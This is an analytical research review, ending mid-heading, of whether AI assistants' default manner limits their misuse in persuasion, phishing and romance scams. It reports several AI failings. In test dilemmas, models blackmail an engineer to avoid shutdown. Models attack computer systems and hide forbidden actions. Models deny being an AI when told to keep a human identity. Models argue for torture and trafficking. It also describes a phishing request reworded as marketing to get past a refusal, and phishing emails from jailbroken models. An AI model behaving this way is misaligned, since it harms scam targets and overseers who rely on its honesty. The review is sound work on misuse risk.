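Gemini had little reason to refuse in these experiments because its goals were mild. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the goal is plainly harmful. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval instructs a model to persuade someone of one of 600 statements, which range from "cake is better than pie" to support for terrorism. GPT-4o plays the person, who initially disagrees. It also judges whether each of the model's replies tries to persuade, and its judgments matched human ones 84% of the time.

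No real person reads the messages, so the test measures a model's willingness to persuade, not its effect on people. It also counts rational and manipulative attempts alike, so a model that argues for a terrible cause using only true statements gets the same score as one that lies.

All the models argued for the harmless statements. Of 100 statements that promoted acts such as torture and human trafficking, GPT-4o argued for 59, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for around 30%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 refused almost every time.

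Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often neither refused nor argued for the act. In one conversation, it defended the study of a crime instead of the crime. These replies are the closest the test comes to showing restraint after a refusal fails, though Kowal and colleagues note that Qwen may have been unable to make some of the arguments. When they removed GPT-4o's safeguards, its refusals and its few evasive replies both nearly disappeared, so any restraint in that model did not outlast its refusals.

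*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the most harmful statements less than 10% of the time, but still argued for most conspiracy theories. Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of the most harmful statements, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting and 25% on a high one, so a user's choice of setting can make a large difference.

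The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, used manipulative tactics in only 8.8% of its replies when it had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a model can accept a terrible aim and still be fairly restrained in how it pursues a milder one. A low rate of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful work.

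Willingness also changed unpredictably between releases. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a shorter account of the original tests, reported that Google had started work on the problem after hearing of the results. By then, the latest Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme aims than earlier versions. Gemini 3 Pro reversed that improvement within months, which counts against premise 4, that the manner is stable enough to rely on.

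Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google's reading of an earlier comparison between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Google found that the newer model manipulated more often but saw no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled on average, and that the study had too few participants to show whether this was due to chance. The study of 10,101 people doesn't settle the dispute, because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

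### Whether training can make restraint hold

A developer can't train a model on every lie a fraudster might ask for, so the model's reluctance to deceive will hold widely only if the training *generalises*, meaning that what the model learns in one kind of situation carries over to others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can make a model more reluctant to deceive or manipulate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

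A very different set of examples, in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked about as well with a small fraction of the text. This training changed how the model acted when it had its own decisions to make, even though Claude had none to make in the examples. The model also did better on a broader set of automated safety tests than models trained on dilemmas like those in the original tests.

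Training models on descriptions of good character also helped. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later training, so developers can apparently teach a fairly durable disposition that extends beyond the training examples.

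In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on one test can therefore be misleading. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, but better scores on those benchmarks don't by themselves show that the models will behave better elsewhere.

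Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse on a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model had become detached from the character that its safety training gave it. This fits the earlier finding that a prompt assigning another character removes much of a model's harmlessness. It also counts against premise 1, because fraudsters can assign characters too.

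Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about training in general. Lindsey, who belongs to the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These attempts at deception did not depend on a user requesting them.

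Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several such attacks partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened during tests, so the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Even so, an instruction to persuade someone by any means is also a narrow task, and a model that puts the task first might be dishonest to complete it.

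Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods generalise well on the tests they chose, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. One of the later incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, so the methods have not solved the problem, though they may have reduced it.

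None of this research tested whether a model holds back when it writes persuasive messages for a user. The behavior carried over from giving advice to acting alone, which is a large change, so it could plausibly carry over to persuasion too. But the dilemmas made clear which choice was wrong and whom it would hurt. If the fraudster claims to work for the bank and asks for help with a routine letter, nothing in the request shows that anyone is being deceived, so even a perfectly honest disposition would not stop the model from writing it.

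## Phishing emails written by language models

Many phishing experiments count clicks by people who don't know which of their emails are fake, so they resemble real fraud more closely than the persuasion experiments do. The results suggest that model-written emails can fool about as many people as human-written ones. But we can't tell from these results what effect the default manner had, because the emails also differed in their stories, facts or recipients.

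*Generic phishing* sends everyone the same message, such as a notice about an expiring password. *Personalised phishing*, or spear phishing, uses facts about the recipient, such as their employer, job or current project. Personalising the message once took an attacker time for every target, but a model can now do much of the work for a few cents.

### Why a polished email may do well

Bad writing used to give many phishing emails away. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues point out in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024) that models can remove the typos and poor language even if the attacker has little skill. Heiding and Lermen add that models help fraudsters work across languages.

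The formal, impersonal prose of tuned models also suits an email that claims to come from a bank or a personnel department, so the default manner could make such an email more convincing with no effort from the fraudster. It may suit other senders less well. A colleague who wants a document looked at might send one line with no greeting, so three courteous paragraphs would look strange. The effect of the default manner therefore probably depends on whom the email imitates, and an average over many kinds of email could hide that it helps some and hurts others.

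### The early experiments

At first, people wrote more effective phishing emails than language models did. Bethany and colleagues describe an experiment in which human-written emails deceived more people than emails by GPT-3, a model that came out before ChatGPT.

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, tested the newer GPT-4 on 112 people at a university who had signed up for marketing emails. All the emails offered something from Starbucks. The researchers compared an existing scam email, one written by GPT-4, one they designed by hand using the V-Triad, and one GPT-4 wrote from a request that followed the V-Triad. The V-Triad is a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant.

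*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with 101 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the click rates from both experiments.

| Email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam or spam | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by a model | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
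| Written by a model with expert help | 43–81% | 56% |

The 2023 experiment came fairly close to testing the default manner. ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email, but it wrote one when the request looked like ordinary marketing. That request limited the length and did not specify a tone. The email got more clicks when the request followed the V-Triad. If we treat the V-Triad version as the alternative manner, the default version's click rate was 30% lower using the low ends of the ranges and 46% lower using the high ends.

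The emails also differed in content, though. GPT-4's first email left out the university's name, and the improved request corrected this. A student may well pay more attention to an offer that names their own university, however politely it is worded. The groups were also small, with about 28 people in each, so even a gap this wide could be due to chance.

The researchers asked everyone why they had or hadn't clicked, and often the same cue had attracted some people and put others off. A change of manner might therefore change which people click while the click rate stays about the same.

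In January 2024, Bethany and colleagues reported a test on the roughly 9,000 staff of a large public university. They studied *lateral phishing*, in which the email comes from a hijacked account inside the recipient's organisation. Overall, emails written by a language model worked as well as emails written by communications professionals. Both kinds worked about equally well when the sender appeared to be the recipient's supervisor, but the model's emails did significantly better when they were about a current event at the university.

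The researchers also questioned 34 employees who had entered data after clicking. The employees mainly cited the sender, the email's apparent relevance, and how urgent it sounded. Only the urgency depends much on wording. A model whose emails ask people to act "whenever convenient" might deceive fewer of them, but it can give an email a trusted sender and a relevant subject without changing its manner.

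By the end of 2024, Claude had matched the human experts, at 54% each. Claude's emails used a profile of each recipient that an AI agent had compiled from the web, while the experts sent one email about a research project to their whole group. The personal detail may have made up for weaker writing, so the result doesn't show that Claude wrote as well as the experts. With about 25 people per group, the true gap could also have been nearly 30 percentage points in either direction.

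Claude also wasn't writing in its default manner, because the researchers had built established persuasion techniques into the requests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) is a later version of this work with the same 101 participants, so it doesn't count as a second test.

### A test on 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) is the largest comparison of generic and personalised emails. About 7,700 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany each received one email as part of the university's phishing training. All staff received a warning a week before the first emails went out, which probably made them more careful than usual.

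The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. They sent personalised emails to most of this group and generic emails to 600 of them. Everyone without public information got generic emails.

Small open models picked out facts about each recipient from up to five web pages, wrote a profile, chose a suitable fictional sender and wrote a personalised email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same job by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two to write each email.

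| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the emails personalised by a model, but they divide by the number of emails sent. The table uses the number delivered, as the paper does for the other three rates.

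Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. Part of that increase arises because people with no public information about them got only generic emails and clicked on them less often. Among people with public information, generic emails got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. Personalisation raised the click rate by nearly 80% over that figure, still a large gain and very unlikely to be chance.

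### What the generic emails show about style

The click rates for the model's generic email and the human-written one differed by only 0.4 points. The model's default manner is therefore unlikely to lose a fraudster most of their clicks, at least at a university that had often trained its staff to spot phishing.

This experiment can't rule out a moderate penalty. The human email's true advantage could plausibly be as large as 1.6 percentage points, and the model's as large as 0.9. At these low click rates, a 25% shortfall would be only about one point, which is within that range.

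The two emails also used different pretexts. The human-written one was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, based on a template from earlier training. The model's email invited staff to take part in a survey about communication at the university. Staff may have learned to distrust password notices, which would have given the model's email an advantage. In the hospital study by Ho and colleagues, the choice of pretext alone changed click rates seventeenfold, so a better pretext could easily mask the effect of a weaker style.

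The researchers also had GPT-4o write three drafts and chose the one that best suited the experiment. The result therefore applies to a selected draft rather than whatever the model wrote first, though a fraudster could also choose among drafts.

Even a perfect comparison between the human and model emails would measure the model's uplift over human writers, not the clicks lost to its default manner. A human template for a password notice may be just as formal as a model's email. If formality reduced clicks on both, their click rates would be equal, even though the model might have done better in another manner.

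Czybik and colleagues also review two larger studies of generic emails. In a study by Marie Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, click rates for model-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and some of these emails did better than traditional ones. In Nathan Sniegowski's master's thesis, with 23,743 recipients, emails from models trained for the task often seemed more credible, partly because of their polish. This gives some support to the idea that a polished manner helps the fraudster, though people who find an email credible may not click on it.

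### Why the personalised emails differed

The gap between the two kinds of personalised email looks like strong evidence that models write weaker scams. Putting the two click rates into the formula gives

shortfall = 1 − 10.4/24.2 ≈ 57%

But the formula requires everything except the manner to stay the same, and here almost everything could change. The human and the models started from the same public information but didn't necessarily use the same facts. The models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and an email about somebody else's research would fail in any style. They also sometimes wrote vague profiles, and Czybik and colleagues regard the quality of the profiles as the main weakness of the automated emails.

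The model that wrote the emails was also very different from a typical assistant. It was a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, that the researchers had trained further on example phishing emails written by GPT-4o, and they asked it for short emails. We can therefore infer little from its emails about the default manner of a commercial assistant. Larger models might also have chosen better facts, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the open models in a small trial with volunteers.

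The human result depends on one expert and 24 clicks. Its plausible range is about 17% to 34%, so the lead over the models is real, but another expert might have done much better or worse. This person's style cannot be separated from their judgement about what would interest each recipient.

People with the most public information about them clicked on only 6.3% of the emails personalised by a model, about half the rate for people with less (12.7% and 12.1%). This might be because of how models write. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. That explanation would fit the political experiments, in which models that offered few facts were less persuasive.

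However, the median share of the profile's words that appeared in the email was nearly the same for both groups, at 17% for people with the most information and 18% for the others. People with large public profiles might just be more careful. They clicked on generic emails slightly less often than the others, but that comparison is based on only ten clicks, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

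A fraudster may not care much about the gap, because the automated emails are cheap. Producing 4,010 of them cost about $120, or $0.03 each. The expert spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails. To get as many clicks, a fraudster would need about 233 automated emails, which would cost about $7.

Recipients who clicked could fill in a survey about the email. Those who had received an email personalised by a model reported feeling little pressure to click, which suggests that such an email can work without threats or deadlines. Only 19 people completed the survey, though, and it didn't include anyone who hadn't clicked, so we don't know whether more pressure would have persuaded some of them.

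### Text messages without instructions about tone

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI had overtaken people at phishing. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* said that AI-written messages fooled people 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. Both figures come from an experiment at Brigham Young University in Utah that began about three years earlier, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026).

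In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had 25 people each rank 12 printed text messages, half written by GPT-4 and half by students, and mark the point in the ranking above which they would click. Participants would have clicked on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students', but the true difference could be anywhere from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. In the latest version of the paper, published in August 2026, the researchers conclude that the experiment shows neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equal.

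KSL also reported that AI did as well as humans or better in 80% of cases. The paper's count by participant is 18 out of 25, or 72%, including six ties.

In this experiment, GPT-4 and the students received the same simple request for a text message, which included the recipient's details but did not specify a tone. GPT-4's messages may therefore be closer to its default manner than those in most of the other experiments. GPT-4's messages were about 40% longer than the students', and 66% of them contained emojis, compared with 2% of the students'.

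Six of the 25 participants brought up emojis when explaining what made a message convincing or suspicious, and all six said emojis made it less credible. Others complained about a sales-like tone. Yet GPT-4's messages did no worse overall, so either these habits prevented few clicks or something else in the messages made up for them.

Message length may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 30% higher odds that a participant would click. After the researchers adjusted for length and topic, GPT-4's estimated advantage shrank by more than half, although both estimates are uncertain. This is consistent with the quiz experiment, in which Claude's longer messages may have helped it persuade people. But the researchers did not assign lengths at random, and longer messages can also contain more personal detail.

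The students are a weak standard of comparison. They had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages each, and the researchers discarded a third of the results as incomplete or unusable. A professional fraudster would probably have done better. The students' messages also often lacked a real link, so the researchers added a shortened one. Ten participants said that shortened links worried them, which may have made GPT-4's messages look better by comparison.

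Participants correctly guessed whether GPT-4 or a student had written a message only 52% of the time, which is about chance. A computer program could tell the messages apart about 89% of the time, even after the researchers had removed emojis and punctuation and made the messages the same length. So the model's style was detectable, but participants couldn't recognise it.

In theory, the default manner could also protect people by helping spam filters, which could use such traces to catch phishing emails. In Braunschweig, however, the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails. Many honest senders also write with AI, so a filter that blocked anything in a model's style would block much legitimate mail.

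### What workers said about courtesy

The same group later asked people directly what made emails convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied details about their jobs and then rated phishing emails that GPT-4o had tailored to them. The emails used four levels of detail. The least detailed mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed added the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project.

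The share of emails that participants said they would click on rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest, which is about 1.35 times as many. KSL reported that an email mentioning a colleague is 2.3 times more likely to get a click than one from a generic organisation. That figure seems to come from an odds ratio of 2.29 between the highest and lowest levels, and an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common.

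Participants then explained what was and wasn't convincing about their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails. Of the 701 usable answers, 325 mentioned style, and the same number mentioned personal details. Some participants praised a casual or professional tone that matched their own workplace. Others objected to flattery, excessive friendliness and stock phrases. One wrote that stock courtesies made an email "more than likely a scam".

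Survey comments on the emails give some support to the prediction that stock courtesy puts readers on guard. Comments about style were 47% positive and 53% negative. The split was nearly even partly because the survey asked for a strength and a weakness of each email, but 67% of comments about personal details in the same survey were positive. Style therefore seems to have helped these emails less than personal details did.

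What people say about an email may not reflect what makes them click, as the trust ratings in the fundraising experiment showed. These participants also knew that every email was fake and were looking for faults, so a courtesy that seemed suspicious to them might go unnoticed by someone skimming a real inbox.

The courtesies don't come purely from GPT-4o's default manner either, because the request limited the length, asked for engaging emails and called for a casual tone in unofficial ones. Some of the emails still had the stock greetings and sign-offs that participants disliked, so short instructions may not remove all of a model's habits. This weakly supports premise 1, because the habits remained in phishing emails.

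GPT-4o may also have shown some restraint. For the most detailed emails, it was given the name of a real colleague. It mentioned that colleague in 300 of the 358 emails but never wrote as if the colleague had sent them. Francia and colleagues suggest that safety training could explain this, or that the request didn't make clear who the sender should be. Either way, this may not have protected anyone. Participants said they would click on 47.3% of the emails that mentioned a colleague, more than for any other kind of sender, although these emails also had the most personal detail.

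### Emails from jailbroken models

Heiding and Lermen sent older volunteers phishing emails written by models whose refusals they had bypassed. This meets the condition in the claim about the default manner, which concerns misuse after refusals fail. Of the 108 volunteers, 12 clicked. The table breaks down the results by model family and gives the range of click rates consistent with each count.

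| Model family | Emails sent | Clicks | Plausible click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's models | 91 | 8 | 5–16% |
| xAI's Grok | 83 | 3 | 1–10% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0–9% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 33 | 0 | 0–10% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 22 | 1 | 1–22% |

It would be tempting to conclude that GPT's more careful manner protected the volunteers and that Meta's put them at risk. The counts are far too small for that. If every model's emails had the same true click rate of 4.5%, a batch of 33 would still get no clicks about 22% of the time. The emails also used different templates, so a model's result depends partly on the stories it told. (The counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the total that the paper gives.)

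The experiment left out the most cautious replies, because volunteers received only emails that a model had written. In a separate test of 240 requests to six models, Heiding and Lermen counted a reply as a refusal if it gave only vague information or explained how to defend against phishing. If caution makes some models answer too vaguely to produce a usable email, that protection appears in the refusal rate, not the click rate.

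A reply still counted as a jailbreak if it carried a disclaimer, such as a note that the email was for educational purposes only. A fraudster would normally leave out such a note, but it could reach the recipient if software sent the model's entire reply without anyone reading it. Unchecked output does contain mistakes, since Czybik and colleagues had to remove four unsuitable emails before sending the rest. However, a fraudster would probably notice a disclaimer fairly soon, so it would protect only the first few recipients.

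Heiding and Lermen print one request to a Meta model in full. It openly stated that the aim was to scam people, and the model wrote the email without a warning. The request also set the length and tone and ruled out some stock phrases, so it did not test the default manner. It still counts against premise 3, that attackers leave the manner in place, because specifying a style took no special skill and was part of the same request as the scam. However, the request came from researchers, and fraudsters may use chat models differently.

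### The comparison that no study has made

No published experiment seems to have compared a phishing email in a model's default manner with the same email in another manner by sending each version to a random half of one group. This would measure the shortfall directly. The researchers would fix the supposed sender, story, facts and link, and have a model write the email without style instructions. The same model would then rewrite it in another manner, and someone would check that no facts had changed.

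Such a test would need many recipients, because few people click. At the 4% click rate of the generic emails in Braunschweig, detecting 25% fewer clicks would take about 5,300 recipients for each version. At a 10% click rate, it would take about 2,000 for each. Czybik and colleagues sent personalised emails from a model to more than 3,000 people. If they had written half of those emails in a different manner, they could probably have detected a drop in clicks of about a quarter without adding recipients.

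The experiment should include several kinds of sender, since courtesy may make a fake bank more convincing but a fake colleague less so. It should also compare the default manner with more than one alternative, and record how many people enter a password and how many report the email. These measures matter because a polite email might get as many clicks as a blunt one but give people more time to become suspicious before they enter a password.

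Universities and companies already send simulated phishing emails to thousands of their own staff, with rules to protect the people who click. Adding a second version of the email to one of these exercises would take little extra work, and it could replace much of the guesswork about whether a model's manner makes its scams less effective.

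## Being taken for a person in a long chat

Someone who guesses that software wrote an email that appears to come from their bank may still believe it, because real banks use such software too. But a romance scam depends on the victim believing that their new friend is a person. Any habit that reveals the model could therefore protect people, and a chat that lasts for weeks gives them many chances to notice one.

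The best evidence that an assistant's default manner weakens misuse comes from casual chat. In one experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human half as often when it had minimal instructions as when it was told to play a character. But a written description of the character was enough to close that gap, and workers in scam compounds report that they already tell chat models what tone to use.

### The Turing test with and without a character

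In the game the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*) ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as the judge and the human competitor. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. Games lasted up to five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters.

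They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied facts about the game and recent news. The other added a description of a character, including how that character writes. The table shows how often judges picked the model as the human, with the shortfall calculated from the two rates.

| Model and judges | Minimal prompt | With a character | Shortfall |
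|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, students | 27.7% | 69.2% | 60% |
| GPT-4.5, online participants | 42.1% | 75.5% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, all judges | 35.5% | 72.8% | 51% |
| Llama, students | 26.4% | 45.4% | 42% |
| Llama, online participants | 47.1% | 64.7% | 27% |
| Llama, all judges | 38.2% | 56.3% | 32% |

Judges chose between the AI and a real person, so an AI picked as the human 50% of the time was one they couldn't tell apart from a person. When GPT-4.5 was given a character to play, judges picked it more often than they picked the real person.

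With the minimal prompt, both models did clearly worse than 50% against students, but the difference from 50% against online participants could be chance. The students averaged 21 years old and were competing alongside classmates, so they could ask about slang or campus life. The online participants averaged 39 and had no such common ground. A stranger's target is probably more like the online participants, and the evidence that they can spot a model is weaker.

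The 51% and 32% reflect more than the default manner. Even the minimal prompt told the model to pass as human, and an assistant without that instruction would often fail by saying that it is an AI. Judges asked directly whether it was one in 19% of games. The 300-character limit also kept every model brief, so a habit of writing long replies could hardly count against it. Both points suggest that an assistant left at its defaults would do even worse than these figures imply. But the character description gave the model personal details to talk about as well as a way of talking, so some of the improvement came from content.

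A written instruction removed the shortfall, whatever its true size. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones as saying that it is relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people. Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. If so, the shortfall comes from the models' poor judgement, and later models could overcome it without the instruction.

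Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with 205 people and 396 games. They used GPT-5 with the same character because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. The median conversation had 22 messages, and judges were no more accurate in conversations with more messages. Giving judges more time therefore seems to do little to protect them against a model with a well-described character. The longer version didn't include the minimal prompt, so we don't know whether the default manner becomes easier to spot over time. In the five-minute games, judges did better against Llama when the game went on longer.

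### What gave the models away

Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27% of reasons), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges said only that they had a feeling.

Judges were right most often when they pointed to how someone handled questions or to something the person didn't know, though these were not the reasons they gave most often. Being unable to answer an easy question seems human, so an assistant that can answer anything may not pass for a person. This suggests that a model's thoroughness gives it away at least as much as its wording does.

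Politeness may also make a model less likely to be taken for a person. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as the human in 23% of games, about as often as they picked GPT-4o with the minimal prompt (21%). Some who chose ELIZA said it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, so they evidently expected a machine to be polite.

Tone seems harder to change than length. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared people's comments in online discussions with comments by models playing a persona. The models' comments were about as long as the human ones but more positive and less toxic. When the models joined discussions that already contained more human comments, their tone became slightly closer to the human one but remained clearly different.

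Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues found something similar in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to social media posts in the style of particular users, and a computer program could tell these from human replies at least 85% of the time. After the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more human, the program was still right 70–80% of the time, and emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences. Tuned models were easier to spot than base models, which suggests that post-training adds to the differences from human writing.

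Most of these models were small, and here too a human reader might miss what a program detects. Some leftover cheerfulness may not hurt a romance scam, since people expect a new admirer to be more pleasant than a stranger arguing about politics on Reddit.

A fraudster may instead pretend to be someone the victim already knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, studied this with groups of three friends. One friend chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person, and had to decide which was telling the truth. Participants chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, about as often as they would by guessing.

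The researchers then built a system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's private messages, an archive few fraudsters would have. Its instructions ruled out typical assistant habits. Against friends who were also imitating the author, judges who knew the author picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Against the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs clearly from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large effect would have shown up. The researchers didn't test a version that kept its assistant habits, so the study can't show how much those habits would have weakened the imitation.

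Messages between human players in that study averaged seven words, so an assistant that replied in paragraphs would have stood out at once.

### A week with a friendly stranger

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closest to testing a model in a real romance scam. The researchers told participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. In fact, one partner was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a person from a university who had trained for six hours. Both followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

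Participants trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust and how connected they felt, but less clear for how reliable they thought their partner was. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 10 participants (46%) and the human persuaded 4 (18%).

The model did not write in its default manner, because the researchers considered long, perfectly written replies an obstacle and built software around the model to change them. They also had to deal with problems unrelated to style, such as a chat model normally waiting for the other person to speak first. They thought small details would otherwise have given the model away immediately.

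Friendliness, by contrast, seems to have helped the scam. Participants described the model as a good listener and pleasant company, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". This fits the earlier experiments in which a fairly warm chatbot won more trust than a cold one. The researchers point out that chat assistants are known for being friendly and upbeat, so a fraudster could keep that part of the default manner and remove the part that hindered the scam. But the model also had instructions to be emotionally attentive, so we can't credit all of its warmth to the default manner.

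Friendliness could also make people suspicious. One participant found the model's answers so nice and caring that they asked whether it was using AI, but they believed its denial. More often, participants had doubts because the model seemed to know so much, which is also what the most accurate judges noticed in the Turing test. Nearly everyone who had doubts eventually decided that they were talking to a person.

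When the researchers revealed that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, with participants reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. The clues were there, but participants didn't act on them because they weren't looking for a machine. Turing test results probably overstate how often the default manner would alert a victim, because the judges know that one of the two is a machine. But a real victim has a little more reason for doubt than these participants, because nobody trustworthy has vouched for the stranger.

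The most direct protection an assistant could offer is to admit that it is an AI. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI. Developers train assistants to be open about this, but the instruction to maintain a human identity overrode that training every time. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

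### What the week can't tell us

The experiment measured uplift over a human partner but had no unaltered model for comparison, so we can't tell whether Claude in its default manner would have persuaded fewer people, or any at all.

Even the comparison with humans is uncertain. With 22 people, the gap between 46% and 18% could be chance unless everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. Participants sent the model 70–80% of all their messages, so they may have trusted it more partly because they had talked to it more. They may have talked to it more because of its manner, or because the human partners, who did this as part of their normal jobs, put in less effort.

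The human partners also lacked a real scammer's months of practice. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money, and participants had agreed to keep chatting, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. On the other hand, most participants came from a university community and may have been harder to fool than the people scammers choose.

### What scam workers ask chat models for

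The same researchers interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, mostly as victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, almost entirely by text. Senior staff took over to ask for large sums.

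From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to translate, to draft replies based on the chat so far, and to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as an upper-class professional's. Managers in some operations had begun to hand out prompts that had worked well, including requests for an affectionate tone.

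This is the most direct evidence on premise 3, that attackers leave the assistant's default manner in place, and it counts against that premise. In the phishing experiments, researchers specified the tone, but here criminals routinely did so themselves, and many of them were coerced workers with only a few weeks' training.

However, the tone scammers want is sometimes close to the assistant's default. Polished prose suits a scam worker posing as a wealthy professional, much as it suits messages from a fake bank. The worker also copies each reply into the chat and can cut anything that looks odd.

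None of the insiders reported a model running a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage, by itself. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. If models become cheaper than that labour, messages may go out without anyone checking them, and more of the default manner could reach the victim. But whoever builds the system would need to set the tone only once for thousands of conversations.

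The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivors' networks and personal contacts. The 34 out of 34 result therefore shows that these practices were well established in the operations the researchers reached, but not that every scam operation uses ChatGPT.

A friendly manner may also help a scam get past content filters. The researchers ran three filters, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on 250 invented romance-scam dialogues that covered the stages before any request for money. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the dialogues, but every flag was a false alarm about an innocent remark, and no filter detected the scam itself. By contrast, Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which relied on threats and urgency. These filters look for harmful content, not machine writing. GPT-4.1 wrote all the dialogues, so results on real conversations might differ.

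### Who recognises machine text

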